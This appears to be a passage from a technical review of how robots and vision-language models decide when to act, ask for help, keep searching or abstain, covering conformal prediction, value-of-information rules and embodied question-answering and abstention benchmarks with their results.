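KnowNo's plans reached both targets, but in the food test the robot needed help in almost every trial. In the kitchen the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E over A and B. Its plans still reached the 85% target, but only because it asked for help in 86% of cases. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces such requests by training the language model to work with conformal prediction.

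*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan. The system samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a VLM choose among descriptions of those outcomes or "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks what the person wants. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over and correct its movements, and learns from the correction.

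Yuan and colleagues found that the VLM was overconfident when all the options were wrong in the same way. For example, a person might ask the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, when all ten movements it can choose from lead to the right-hand hole. The VLM tends to accept the right-hand hole and overlook that the person may be left-handed. They therefore make it list the person's possible intentions first, which shifts some probability to "none of the above". In a task with a cup and two bins, a person had to step in for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when the person watched and decided when to intervene.

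### The threshold for grasping

Koh and colleagues apply conformal prediction to the hypotheses about the target. They ran 20 calibration episodes and, for each one, recorded the lowest probability the robot ever gave the true hypothesis. The episode's score is 1 minus that probability. For an acceptable failure rate of 10%, the threshold is the 19th smallest score, which was 0.937, so a hypothesis stays in the prediction set if its probability is at least 0.063.

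The robot may grasp an object only when a single hypothesis remains and it fits the instruction. A separate check confirms that the arm can reach the object without a collision. In the example with one can, the set starts with all four hypotheses. The first result eliminates "absent", at 0.054, and the second eliminates "outside" and "unobserved". The robot may then grasp the can.

Koh and colleagues do not claim a coverage guarantee for this rule, because they had inspected the calibration episodes while developing the system. The ranking argument works only if a new episode is as likely as any calibration episode to go badly. If the developers changed the system after seeing those 20 episodes, it may do better on them than on new ones, and the threshold may exclude too many hypotheses. With so few episodes, the threshold also depends entirely on the second-worst one.

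The rule can also become looser as the robot detects more objects. With one object there are three rival hypotheses, and if each is below 0.063, the remaining hypothesis must be above 0.81. With five objects there are 11 rivals, so in principle the robot could grasp at a belief of only 0.31.

### Choosing the cheapest action

Among the actions open to it, the robot chooses the one with the lowest expected cost. Let b be its belief in the hypothesis it would act on, and a its belief that the target is absent. The costs are

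grasping: 0.008 + (1 − b) + 0.5 · b · (1 − 6/7)

leaving: 0.8 · (1 − a)

The estimated chance that a grasp works is 6/7. Moving the camera carries a penalty of 0.004 or 0.005, depending on the viewpoint, and lifting the cover carries a penalty of 0.160. The expected penalty for whatever the robot does next is added to these.

Suppose the robot has detected two similar cans in the container, under a cover that hides part of both. It gives can A a 0.5 probability of being the target and can B 0.4, with 0.05 each for "unobserved" and "absent". If one of the cans is the target, a view from another angle would identify the right one 95% of the time. Lifting the cover would give equally good evidence, and for simplicity the cover always comes off.

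| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Grasp can A now | 0.54 |
| Leave both cans | 0.76 |
| Move the camera (0.005), then grasp | 0.22 |
| Lift the cover (0.160), then grasp | 0.37 |

The robot moves the camera. The better view reduces the loss from grasping from 0.54 to 0.21, so it is worth getting if the loss from getting it is no more than 0.33. Lifting the cover is therefore also worthwhile if the robot has no viewpoints left to try.

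These penalties make leaving a target behind almost as bad as grasping the wrong object. If the robot were certain that the target was present, grasping an object would have a lower expected penalty than leaving it whenever the robot's belief that it was the target exceeded 0.22. The conformal rule prevents grasps at such low belief. Koh and colleagues chose the penalties by experiment, and a robot that fetches medicine would need a much higher penalty for a wrong grasp.

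The planner looks up to three information-gathering actions ahead, but its predictions do not include the discovery of new objects, which is often the main reason to lift a cover. If the only object in view is clearly not the target, the planner predicts a penalty of 0.160 for lifting the cover and almost no information gain. A separate rule makes the robot lift it anyway. The robot may leave only when it has no information-gathering action left to try, or when "absent" is the only hypothesis in the set.

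### Why the robot cannot tell "hidden" from "absent"

Each result from the VLM concerns an object that the robot has detected. If that object is not the target, the result is equally probable whether the target is under the cover or missing. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the probabilities of "unobserved" and "absent" by the same number, so in the example with one can, "unobserved" stays 1.8 times as probable as "absent".

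Koh and colleagues' system has no observation for "looked and found nothing". The ratio changes only when a new object appears, because part of the probability of "unobserved" then moves to that object. If a thorough look would detect a target 90% of the time when it is present, finding nothing should reduce the ratio from 1.8 to 0.18. CoCo-TAMP, the household planner in the previous section, updates its belief in this way when it searches a kitchen without success.

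The robot can hardly ever conclude that the target is absent, because if no new object appears, "unobserved" stays in the set for as long as "absent" does. The robot leaves because it has run out of things to try. Koh and colleagues therefore define leaving as declining to grasp, not as a finding that the target is absent.

### Tests with and without the safeguards

Koh and colleagues tested the system in 25 simulated episodes, five of each kind. The strongest competitor was IntroPlan, which uses a language model and worked examples to choose actions. The last four columns show versions of Koh and colleagues' system with parts removed.

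| Scene | Full system | IntroPlan | No memory of earlier views | No conformal rule | No option to leave | Neither rule nor option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target in plain view | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Target partly hidden | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Container with a cover | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Similar objects | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Target absent | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 25 | 19 | 12 | 18 | 19 | 13 | 17 |

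Of the five methods compared, only the full system succeeded at least once in every kind of scene. Its lead over IntroPlan is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 57–88% for the full system and 30–67% for IntroPlan. Koh and colleagues also adapted the competing methods to their own robot and perception software, and used the same episodes during development.

It is less clear which parts of the system matter. Without the conformal rule, the robot still succeeded 19 times, perhaps because moving the camera takes so little effort that it usually collects enough evidence. A version that treated an object's identity and position as independent succeeded 20 times. Another version succeeded 21 times, even though it predicted the same future observations under every hypothesis, so its planner could not predict that another look would be informative. Differences this small may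 be due to chance, but there is no sign in these results that the planner's predictions helped. The rule against leaving early may already have made the robot look often enough.

The full system retrieved the target in 14 of the 20 episodes that contained one. A reduced version, with neither the conformal rule nor the option to leave the object, retrieved it in 17 but failed whenever the target was absent. Leaving the target behind and picking up the wrong object count equally as failures, so the success counts do not show how much harm the safeguards prevented.

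In tests on a real arm, the robot succeeded in all 25 runs, which covered a visible target, a change of viewpoint, a covered container, an absent target and a false report that a grasp had failed. In five more runs, the software falsely reported that a camera movement had failed, and each time the robot gave up on a target that was present. It probably had too little evidence to grasp and could not repeat the movement, because the system allows each information-gathering action only once per episode.

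### A confidence threshold or the value of information

Conformal prediction ties a threshold to a known error rate, but that rate counts every mistake equally. KnowNo would require the same evidence to put a bowl in a microwave as to put it on a shelf if both tasks belonged to the same calibration set. A value-of-information rule takes into account how harmful each mistake would be.

Dong and colleagues show this with two guessing games. In the medical game, where more was at stake, an agent that stopped at 90% confidence would have given a wrong diagnosis after nine questions. The value-of-information agent asked four more and changed its diagnosis. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions at 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca, while the 90% threshold agent would have continued to question 17.

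The best threshold also depends on the penalty for asking a question. Dong and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Flash on a mixture of the two games with different penalties. The scores below are what remained after the penalties were subtracted.

| Price per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (stop at 90% confidence) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (stop at 90% confidence) |
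| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (stop at 50% confidence) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The value-of-information rule did best at the three lowest penalties for asking a question and was beaten at the two highest. With accurate estimates, it should never do worse on average than an agent that asks nothing, so at the highest penalty it must have overestimated the value of asking. Its probability estimates were less well calibrated for diagnoses than for animals. Conformal prediction works without calibrated probabilities but needs labelled examples that resemble future cases.

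A language model does not necessarily make this comparison when it has more time to reason. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4-mini and found that it asked very few questions at any setting above "low". It seemed to use the extra effort to compose an answer. In the cooking tasks, their assistant REVOIR got its better results with about a fifth as many questions as the specially trained model.

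Laouar and colleagues' planner also uses a threshold, but applies it to the value of an observation instead of to confidence. It ignores observations whose value is below the threshold. In three simulated tasks, including one with about 1.5 million possible observations, it scored higher than the other planners they tested. A planner with a bonus for uncertain observations did worst in all three, and in two of them it scored lower than even a planner that ignored every observation.

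Small losses can add up over a long plan. Suppose the threshold is 1% and each reward counts 5% less than the one a step earlier. Laouar and colleagues prove that the total loss is then at most 20% of the highest possible reward. They also warn that the planner may keep ignoring a valuable observation if its search doesn't reveal why the observation matters.

### Asking a person instead of looking

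A robot can also gather information by asking a person, but people and cameras can supply different facts. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, tested this with a robot arm that could look again, ask a person or choose an object. Qwen3.7-Plus, a vision-language model from 2026, made the decisions. In nine real tabletop scenes, they compared this system with two methods that could ask but not move the camera, and one that chose an object immediately.

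The robot that could both look and ask chose correctly in all nine scenes. The two asking methods each chose correctly in seven and failed in the two where the requested medicine was outside the first view. In one of those scenes, one of these methods asked whether the person wanted the white object or the black one. The person picked the white one, and the robot chose the wrong medicine. The robot that could look reported that the requested medicine was not in view, and when the person repeated the request, it searched further and found the box.

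Even if the robot has never seen the box, a person who knows where it is could answer the question "Where is it?". KnowNo's option E allows for such an answer. Liu and Yang conclude that asking cannot reveal an object the robot has never seen, which is true when the question only offers a choice between visible objects.

In other scenes, only the person could supply the missing fact, such as which medicine they wanted when they hadn't named one. Looking first still improved the robot's question, because it could read the labels and offer the medicines by name. One of the methods with a fixed camera could only ask about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern".

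Liu and Yang did not account for the time or effort that looking or asking takes. Their robot took 16 new views to tell apart two volumes of a book with the same title, while the other two methods asked one question. Under a value-of-information rule, the robot would probably have asked the question if the person was nearby and willing to answer.

*MIGU* (2026) applies a rule of this kind to a robot that may ask one yes-or-no question before it acts. The robot compares the value of acting on its best guess with the value of asking about a feature such as colour, size or position. Suppose a person wants one of three cups, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first is red. The robot would succeed half the time if it acted at once, but 80% of the time if it first asked whether the person wants the red cup, because it would pick the first cup after a "yes" and the second after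 a "no".

This calculation assumes that the person answers correctly. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) drops that assumption for a robot that explores a partly unknown area. It models the choice of whether to ask as a POMDP in which the robot cannot directly observe the operator's expertise or whether help would speed up the task at all. The robot has to infer both from its recent movements, its progress and its earlier exchanges with the operator. The downside of asking can also change, for example when many robots share a few human helpers.

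## A robot that explores a building to answer a question

In embodied question answering (EQA), a person asks a robot a question about a building, and the robot answers from what it has already seen or goes to look. The question about the wet bathroom floor is an example.

EQA has two forms, and OpenEQA, a 2024 benchmark, includes both. In one, the agent answers from a recorded tour of the building, with colour images, depth readings and camera positions. In the other, it starts in an unfamiliar building and has to explore before answering. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *ObsGraph*, tested their system on both forms, with more than 1,600 questions about recorded tours and 184 that required exploration.

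An agent that has only a recorded tour of a building cannot go back and look, so it can only answer or abstain. An agent that explores also needs a stopping rule, the condition under which it ends its search and answers. It has to guess if it stops too early, and it wastes time if it keeps exploring after it has seen enough to answer.

### Explore Until Confident

Ren, Clark and colleagues introduced calibrated stopping to EQA in *Explore Until Confident* (2024). They wanted to solve two problems with using a VLM for this task. A VLM does not keep a map of where it has been, and its confidence may be badly calibrated, which can make the robot stop too early or explore for too long. Their robot works as follows:

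1. It marks several points in its camera image, and the VLM estimates which of them lead somewhere relevant to the question.
2. It projects these estimates onto an occupancy map. The result is a semantic value map, which gives a high value to places that look worth visiting.
3. It favours frontiers with high values, so a question about a towel draws it towards a bathroom rather than the nearest unexplored corner.
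4. As it explores, the VLM answers the question by giving a probability to each of several choices. The program keeps every answer above a threshold, which it gets from past searches by conformal prediction, the method KnowNo uses.
5. If only one answer remains, the robot stops and gives it. Otherwise it keeps exploring until it runs out of steps.

Suppose the question is "What colour is the bath towel?" and the threshold is 0.2. The probabilities here are invented.

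| What the robot has seen | White | Blue | Green | Red | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | White, blue |
| Hallway and bedroom | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.08 | White, blue |
| Bathroom, with the towel in view | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Blue |

The robot stops in the bathroom and answers "blue". But if the VLM had started with a stronger prior of 0.75 for white, the other colours might all have fallen below 0.2, and the robot would then have answered "white" from the hallway. Conformal prediction does not rule this out, because it limits how often the true answer drops out of the set across all questions and does not check whether the robot has seen the towel.

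Ren, Clark and colleagues tested their method on HM-EQA, a set of multiple-choice questions they wrote about scanned buildings. It answered 58.4% correctly and used 52% of its step allowance. The allowance is three times the square root of the floor area in square metres, so a home of 100 square metres allows 30 steps. Newer systems have passed that score, partly because they use better models. In *Hierarchical Floorplan-Guided Vision-Language Exploration for Embodied Question Answering*, Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis (2026) reran the 2024 method on 114 HM-EQA questions. It answered 44.7% correctly with GPT-4o and 54.4% with the much newer GPT-5.5, but it also explored for about 60% longer with GPT-5.5.

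### Asking a model whether it has seen enough

Two systems from 2026 do without the conformal set and simply ask GPT-4o whether the robot can answer yet.

*FAST-EQA* (Zhang, Savaliya and colleagues, 2026) first has a language model list the rooms and objects relevant to the question. If the question is whether the bedsheets in the master bedroom and the guest bedroom are the same colour, the list contains both bedrooms and their bedsheets. The robot looks for these rooms by heading for doorways and narrow passages, and it keeps the few most relevant images of each object. It must be in a relevant room and facing into it before it asks GPT-4o whether to stop. This makes a guess from the hallway less likely, but the robot could still stop in the bedroom without a clear view of the bed.

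FAST-EQA was more accurate than Explore Until Confident but searched for longer. It answered 69.2% of HM-EQA questions correctly and used 65% of its allowance. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o's replies varied from run to run, which sometimes ended a search too early.

ObsGraph decides whether to stop separately from where to look next, so that neither decision influences the other. It retrieves the relevant rooms, images and close-ups from its memory, and GPT-4o judges whether they are enough to answer the question. A distant view of a toilet, for example, may not show whether the seat is closed. With a recorded tour, ObsGraph can only search for a better image. When exploring, it can also move closer, step back, change its angle, search the rest of the room or go to a frontier.

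ObsGraph scored 54.5 out of 100 on the 184 questions that required exploration, while an earlier system, 3D-Mem, scored 49.6 with the same version of GPT-4o. ObsGraph's routes were also more efficient. Like Zhang and colleagues, Lee and colleagues measured answers and travel in these tests, but not how often GPT-4o was right when it judged that it had seen enough.

### Stopping at a stated confidence

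In HFLEX-EQA, Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis's own system, the VLM outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 with its answer. The robot stops searching when the confidence reaches 0.8. The table compares HFLEX-EQA with two older methods, all using GPT-5.5 and multiple-choice questions. Each search could last up to 50 steps, where a step is one round of planning.

| Method | OpenEQA: correct | OpenEQA: steps | HM-EQA: correct | HM-EQA: steps |
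|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFLEX-EQA | 75.0% | 4.0 | 57.9% | 4.5 |
| GraphEQA | 35.2% | 1.6 | 50.9% | 3.1 |
| Explore Until Confident | 59.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% | 18.7 |

Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis do not report whether the stated confidence was calibrated, but their averages suggest it was not. Searches on HM-EQA took 4.5 steps on average, so at most about 7% can have reached the 50-step limit. The rest must have ended with a stated confidence of at least 0.8, unless something else cut them short. Even if every search that reached the limit gave a wrong answer, the robot was right in only about 62% of the others.

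It is also hard to tell from these scores how much the stopping rules contributed. Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis attribute GraphEQA's short searches to stopping early, and suggest that HFLEX-EQA used its extra steps to collect more relevant information. But when they gave GraphEQA the correct object and room labels, using Gemini 3.5 Pro, its accuracy on OpenEQA rose from 46.3% to 63.9% while its searches stayed almost as short. Many of its mistakes therefore came from misidentifying what it saw.

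HFLEX-EQA also received a floor plan, which the other two did not. The plan listed the rooms and the connections between them, and Gassol Puigjaner and Alexis made it from the simulator's labels. Without the plan, HFLEX-EQA's accuracy on HM-EQA with Gemini 3.5 Pro fell from 63.2% to 53.5%, the same as Explore Until Confident and slightly below GraphEQA. On OpenEQA, it still had a clear lead without it.

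When run on a real four-legged robot, it answered all seven test questions correctly, but a few search steps could mean a long walk. The robot walked 51 metres to find out whether a fridge and a chair were the same colour.

### Paying for accuracy with steps

In *ASENA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of extra searching. In their system, a coding agent controls the robot, writing and running its own programs for searching and answering. They designed one version to collect plenty of evidence and another to save steps. In a third version, the agent improved its own notes and programs over 17 rounds of practice, without changing the underlying model. They ran this version at low and high reasoning effort. MT-HM3D, the second set of questions, often requires the robot to compare several objects.

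| Version | HM-EQA: correct | HM-EQA: allowance used | MT-HM3D: correct | MT-HM3D: allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed to save steps | 72.2% | 11% | 63.8% | 11% |
| Designed for quality | 78.8% | 22% | 67.1% | 24% |
| Self-improved, low effort | 74.8% | 13% | 64.9% | 8% |
| Self-improved, high effort | 81.2% | 25% | 65.5% | 22% |

In a home of 100 square metres, the self-improved agent took about four more steps per question at high effort. That is about 60 extra steps for each mistake avoided on HM-EQA and about 740 on MT-HM3D, where the gain of 0.6 points may be due to chance. The agent also reasoned for longer at high effort, so the extra steps may not explain all of the improvement.

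A designer can use these averages to choose a setting, but not to tell whether the agent stopped at the right moment on any one question. Stopping two steps too early on one question cancels out stopping two steps too late on another.

### Scoring the decision

The papers on FAST-EQA, ObsGraph, HFLEX-EQA and ASENA report accuracy and steps or travel, but they don't score the stopping decision itself. *SafeVantage* (Lewis, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by scoring what the agent decides at the end of its search. The question is always whether a certain type of object is in the house, and the agent can answer yes, answer no or abstain. The penalty is 5 for a wrong "yes", 2 for a wrong "no" and 0.5 for abstaining. With these penalties, the agent should answer "yes" if the probability that the object is there is above 90%, answer "no" if it is below 25%, and abstain in between.

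Once the agent detects a possible match, it uses a value-of-information rule, choosing its next view by how much it expects the view to reduce this loss, allowing for travel. In 232 simulated houses, its average loss after eight views was 0.384, compared with 0.396 for the best of five other ways of choosing views. It answered 58% of the questions, compared with 38% for that method. An agent that always abstained without moving would have an average loss of 0.5.

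After 12 views the loss was 0.365. The four extra views were therefore worthwhile only if the penalty for each was less than about 0.005 on the same scale. The agent could not decide whether to take them, because Lewis and colleagues fixed the number of views in advance. Their test covers where to look and when to abstain, but not when to stop looking. They mention an earlier EQA system, from *Enter the Mind Palace* (2025), that uses the value of information to decide when to stop.

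### Answering without arriving

In November 2026, Garg, Pandey and colleagues showed in *Answering Without Arriving* that an agent can get a respectable EQA score while seeing almost nothing of the building. They set up 200 episodes in 53 computer-generated houses. In each episode, the agent had to find an object, such as a sink, and then answer multiple-choice questions about what was visible along a reference route to it. The routes ran through anywhere from one room to four or more. Random guessing would get 33.0% of the 800 questions right.

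Garg and colleagues gave the same questions to the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, and varied what it had to go on.

| What the model received with the answer choices | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 39.0% |
| The question and the name of the target room, but no images | 45.4% |
| The question and images from its own exploration | 45.5% |
| The question and images from the replayed reference route | 57.4% |

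The exploring agent never reached its target. It moved 1.03 metres on average. The reference routes ranged from an average of 6.6 metres for one room to 22.9 metres for four or more. Yet the agent answered 364 questions correctly, one more than the model without images.

In one trial run, for example, the agent took eight actions without leaving its starting position, then correctly answered that no toilet had been visible in the kitchen. Kitchens hardly ever contain toilets, so the agent did not need to see the kitchen to answer correctly.

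Garg and colleagues also tested MomaGraph-R1, a model specialised for planning household tasks. It reached no targets either. The test program prompted it for an answer only if it signalled that its search was finished, so it answered 128 of the 800 questions. It got 54 right, which is 42.2% of those it answered and 6.8% of the total.

### Shortcuts in the questions

The equal scores with and without images are partly a coincidence, as the results for each type of question show.

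| Type of question | Number | No images | Own exploration | Replayed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it visible in more than one room? | 131 | 61.1% | 61.1% | 69.5% |
| How many over the whole route? | 120 | 33.3% | 27.5% | 30.5% |
| How many rooms did the robot enter? | 116 | 28.4% | 32.8% | 68.1% |
| Was it there? | 113 | 57.5% | 40.7% | 71.4% |
| Did it go out of view later? | 102 | 36.3% | 61.8% | 39.6% |
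| Which room was it in? | 80 | 65.0% | 46.3% | 65.4% |
| Which came into view first? | 73 | 43.8% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
| Other counts | 65 | 36.9% | 38.5% | 46.2% |

Garg and colleagues found three faults in their own questions:

- **Answers in the text.** The model could often answer four of the eight types, which make up about half the questions, without any images. For "which came into view first?", it got 60.3% right from the answer choices alone. For "which room was it in?", the name of the target room may have given the answer away.
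- **Missing evidence.** For objects that went out of view, the replay often left out the image that mattered. In one example, a bed is visible in the first two images and gone from the third onwards, but the question comes with only the first two. This probably explains why the replay scored below the agent's own exploration.
- **Answers in the number of images.** For "how many rooms did the robot enter?", the number of images supplied with the question was the right answer in 69 of 116 cases. A program that counted the images without looking at them would score 59.5%.

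On the questions that remain after excluding the two types with faulty image selection, the model got 50% right without images, 45% after its own exploration and about 59% with the replay. Its own exploration did not help on these questions, but the comparison isn't perfectly fair because the model received the name of the target room only when it had no images.

The 12-point gap between exploration and replay also has more than one cause. The replay supplied images chosen for each question as well as a complete route, so the gap does not measure how much the agent would have gained just by exploring longer.

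### What a small model can and cannot show

Qwen3-VL-4B has about four billion parameters, which is small for 2026. It chose each action from the current image alone, with no record of what it had already done. The images were only 256 pixels wide, and some questions concerned objects that covered about 33 pixels. Garg and colleagues ran each condition once.

The test program also ended 172 of the 200 runs because the agent had not changed position for eight steps. Turning on the spot counted towards this limit, even though an agent can gather information by turning. The agent was told to find an object and did not know the questions while it explored. The audit therefore did not directly test a stopping rule.

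A stronger model would probably have travelled much further. In one of Cheng and colleagues' navigation tests, GPT-6 Astra followed written directions to the right place in 87 of 100 tasks, using only ordinary mapping and planning tools. But the faults in the questions do not depend on the model. A larger model knows more about where things usually are, so it may be even better at answering without looking.

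### What a test of stopping would have to record

Suppose the bath towel in the earlier example is white after all. One robot guesses "white" from the hallway. Another answers as soon as it sees the towel, and a third sees the towel but searches two more rooms before answering. All three are correct, so accuracy does not distinguish between them. Counting steps doesn't solve the problem, because the robot that guessed took the fewest and would score best.

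A wrong answer is just as hard to interpret. The robot may have stopped too early, or it may have looked straight at a white towel and called it grey. To separate these cases, a test would have to record several things for each question:

- why the search ended: the model's decision, a step limit or a rule in the test program
- at each step, whether the images so far contained enough evidence for the answer
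- the model's answer and confidence at each step, including before it had seen anything
- the answer it would have given if it had continued after the point where it stopped
- the cost of each step, of a wrong answer and of abstaining.

With these records, a researcher could work out how often the robot stopped before it had the evidence, and how far it kept searching once it did. A simulator already provides much of this information. Garg and colleagues' program logs which objects are visible in every image, although their bed example shows that someone still has to check that the chosen images support the answer. They also suggest putting objects in unusual rooms, which would show how much a model relies on its prior.

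When a wrong answer would do little harm, stopping to guess can be better than taking a long walk to gather evidence. Recording the length of the walk and the harm of a wrong answer makes it possible to tell sensible guesses from careless ones, which a count of early stops would not do.

### Training a model to stop

*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, from September 2026, shows that training can affect this decision. In the inspection game from the first section, training cut the number of paid inspections from 14 to eight. Nobody had taught the model a stopping rule for this game. It trained on other tasks, which involved managing stock, planning deliveries and negotiating, and its reward depended only on the final outcome.

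Training also corrected the opposite mistake. In a task with eight items of unknown value, the untrained model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, began choosing after checking four of them. The trained version checked all eight first and got the highest possible score.

On average, though, the score in the inspection game rose only from 0.31 to 0.38, on a scale where 0 means inspecting everything and 1 is the best result possible with hindsight. It rose much more, from 0.35 to 0.77, in a related game in which the model sees one option at a time and cannot go back to an earlier one.

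The model did all of these tasks through software tools. Each inspection had a set fee and returned a number the model could read without error. A robot looking for a towel has to estimate how far it will need to walk, whether the towel will be visible when it gets there, and whether it will recognise the towel.

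## Tests of whether models decline when evidence is missing

The question about the wet bathroom floor comes from AbstainEQA, which Wu and colleagues published in December 2025. An agent can find the answers to only half of AbstainEQA's questions in its images.

Wu and colleagues first measured how often people ask a household robot something it cannot answer. They showed 50 people videos filmed from a robot's point of view inside buildings, and each person wrote ten questions. Two annotators then tried to answer all 500 questions from the videos and found that 32.4% lacked the necessary evidence or context. The participants had seen what the robot saw, so they may have asked about unseen rooms less often than someone at home would.

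The questions that called for abstention fell into five categories:

- The evidence is unavailable, as in "Who put the vase on the table?" when the video starts after the vase was already there.
- The robot would have to do something physical to find the answer, such as open a box.
- The question assumes something false, such as that there is a teddy bear on the bed.
- The wording fits several things, as in "What is on the white cabinet?" in a room with more than one.
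- The answer depends on taste, such as whether a painting is beautiful.

Annotators wrote 1,636 questions of these five kinds, and Wu and colleagues paired them with 1,636 answerable ones from OpenEQA. The table shows abstention recall, which is how often the agent abstains when it should.

| | Evidence unavailable | Physical action needed | False assumption | Unclear wording | Matter of taste | Overall |
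|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.6% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 | 51.9% | 25.1% | 13.2% | 3.7% | 13.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.4% | 20.3% | 10.0% | 10.6% | 14.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 55.2% | 10.9% | 5.9% | 10.9% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.3% | 60.9% | 39.7% | 4.4% | 15.1% | 42.8% |
| People | 99.1% | 98.7% | 94.2% | 88.6% | 75.2% | 91.2% |

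Only the questions in the first two columns are mainly about unseen state, and Gemini 2.5 Pro declined about 74% of them. Its overall figure of 42.8% therefore understates how well it recognises missing evidence. It did worst on questions with unclear wording, where the robot needs to ask the person what they mean, such as which cabinet.

Even so, it answered about one in seven of the questions whose evidence was unavailable, while people answered fewer than one in a hundred. Its recall was much lower when the answer was inside something closed, like the bowl in the cabinet. AbstainEQA assumes the agent has only a camera, but a robot with an arm could open a closed container and look inside.

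### Why recall is not enough

An agent that declines every question has a recall of 100%, so recall should be reported alongside a second measure, such as precision, the share of the agent's abstentions that were justified.

Wu and colleagues tried two prompts that allowed the model to decline. The short one stated that some questions might require abstention, and the detailed one also described the five categories. They tested both on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which answered from recorded tours, and on the exploring robot from *Explore Until Confident*. In the table, accuracy is the share of questions that the system correctly chose to answer or decline. The "wrongly declined" column can be calculated from the other figures because questions that should be answered and questions that should be declined were equally common.

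| System | Prompt | Recall | Wrongly declined | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Standard | 28.6% | 9% | 76.9% | 60.0% |
| | Short | 75.9% | 58% | 56.8% | 59.1% |
| | Detailed | 61.9% | 41% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Exploring robot | Standard | 27.2% | 21% | 56.8% | 53.3% |
| | Short | 81.5% | 65% | 55.7% | 58.4% |
| | Detailed | 99.5% | 100% | 49.9% | 49.7% |

The short prompt nearly tripled the recall of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but the model also declined more than half of the answerable questions, and its accuracy hardly changed. With the detailed prompt, the exploring robot declined all 184 answerable questions and 183 of the 184 unanswerable ones, which is slightly worse than declining every question.

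Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, use a score that gives such a program zero:

score = accuracy on answerable questions × (recall − share wrongly declined)

If the difference in brackets is negative, it counts as zero. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the table above, the difference is 20 points with the standard prompt, 18 with the short one and 21 with the detailed one. The prompts made the model decline more often but did not make it better at choosing which questions to decline.

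Stronger models benefited more from a prompt that told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient. Pramono and colleagues made 1,404 pairs of simulated physics tests. In some pairs, both videos show the same moving objects, but a wall hides the outcome in the second video. In others, the video stops before a chaotic motion settles, or the question has no answer. The table shows the effect of the prompt.

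| Model | Recall, standard prompt | Recall, told to decline | Wrongly declined, standard | Wrongly declined, told to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 18% | 64% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28% | 39% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |

The two larger models became much better at declining the right questions, while the two small ones improved less or wrongly declined many more questions. Wu and colleagues' finding that prompting only changes how readily a model declines may therefore apply mainly to weaker models.

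Without the instruction, recall was especially low when a wall hid the outcome, and the highest rate among the 16 models was GPT-5 Pro's 24%. Yet the models may hold more information about what is missing than their answers show. Pramono and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen3-VL-8B to tell answerable cases from unanswerable ones. It scored up to 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on types of physics scene it had not been trained on. Changing the activations along the direction associated with missing evidence made the model decline more or less often.

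### Learning the wording instead of the scene

In AbstainEQA, fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) seemed to work much better than prompting. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's recall from 26.9% to 83.3% and its accuracy from 59.6% to 86.5%.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the test with random images, and accuracy was 85.9%. A version fine-tuned without images reached 86.5%, the same as the version fine-tuned with the correct images. A simple program that based its answers only on which words appeared in the question also got 85.9%.

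These systems could succeed without the images because answerable and unanswerable questions used different words. "Who", for example, was a strong sign that a question had no answer. The fine-tuned model gave the same reply to "What shape is the mirror?" whether the room had one mirror or several, although the question has a clear answer only when there is one.

The same shortcut may have inflated the first column of the recall table. A model can decline "Who put the vase on the table?" without checking whether the video shows somebody doing it, because such questions rarely have an answer in a video of an empty room. It cannot use that shortcut for the bathroom question, because the wording is the same whether or not the robot has seen the floor. Wu and colleagues suggest building future tests from identical questions about different scenes.

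### Instructions that a robot should not carry out

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models that plan a robot's actions. Its benchmark, RoboAbstention, was released in May 2026 and contains 6,069 instructions about 1,250 photographs from five robotics datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described each photograph, and a program used the descriptions to fill in instruction templates. The instructions include fetching a rubber duck that is not in the picture, finding out whether an orange smells bad, and putting a keyboard inside a cup.

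| Model | All instructions declined | Object not in the picture | Sense or ability the robot lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 75.2% | 44.8% |
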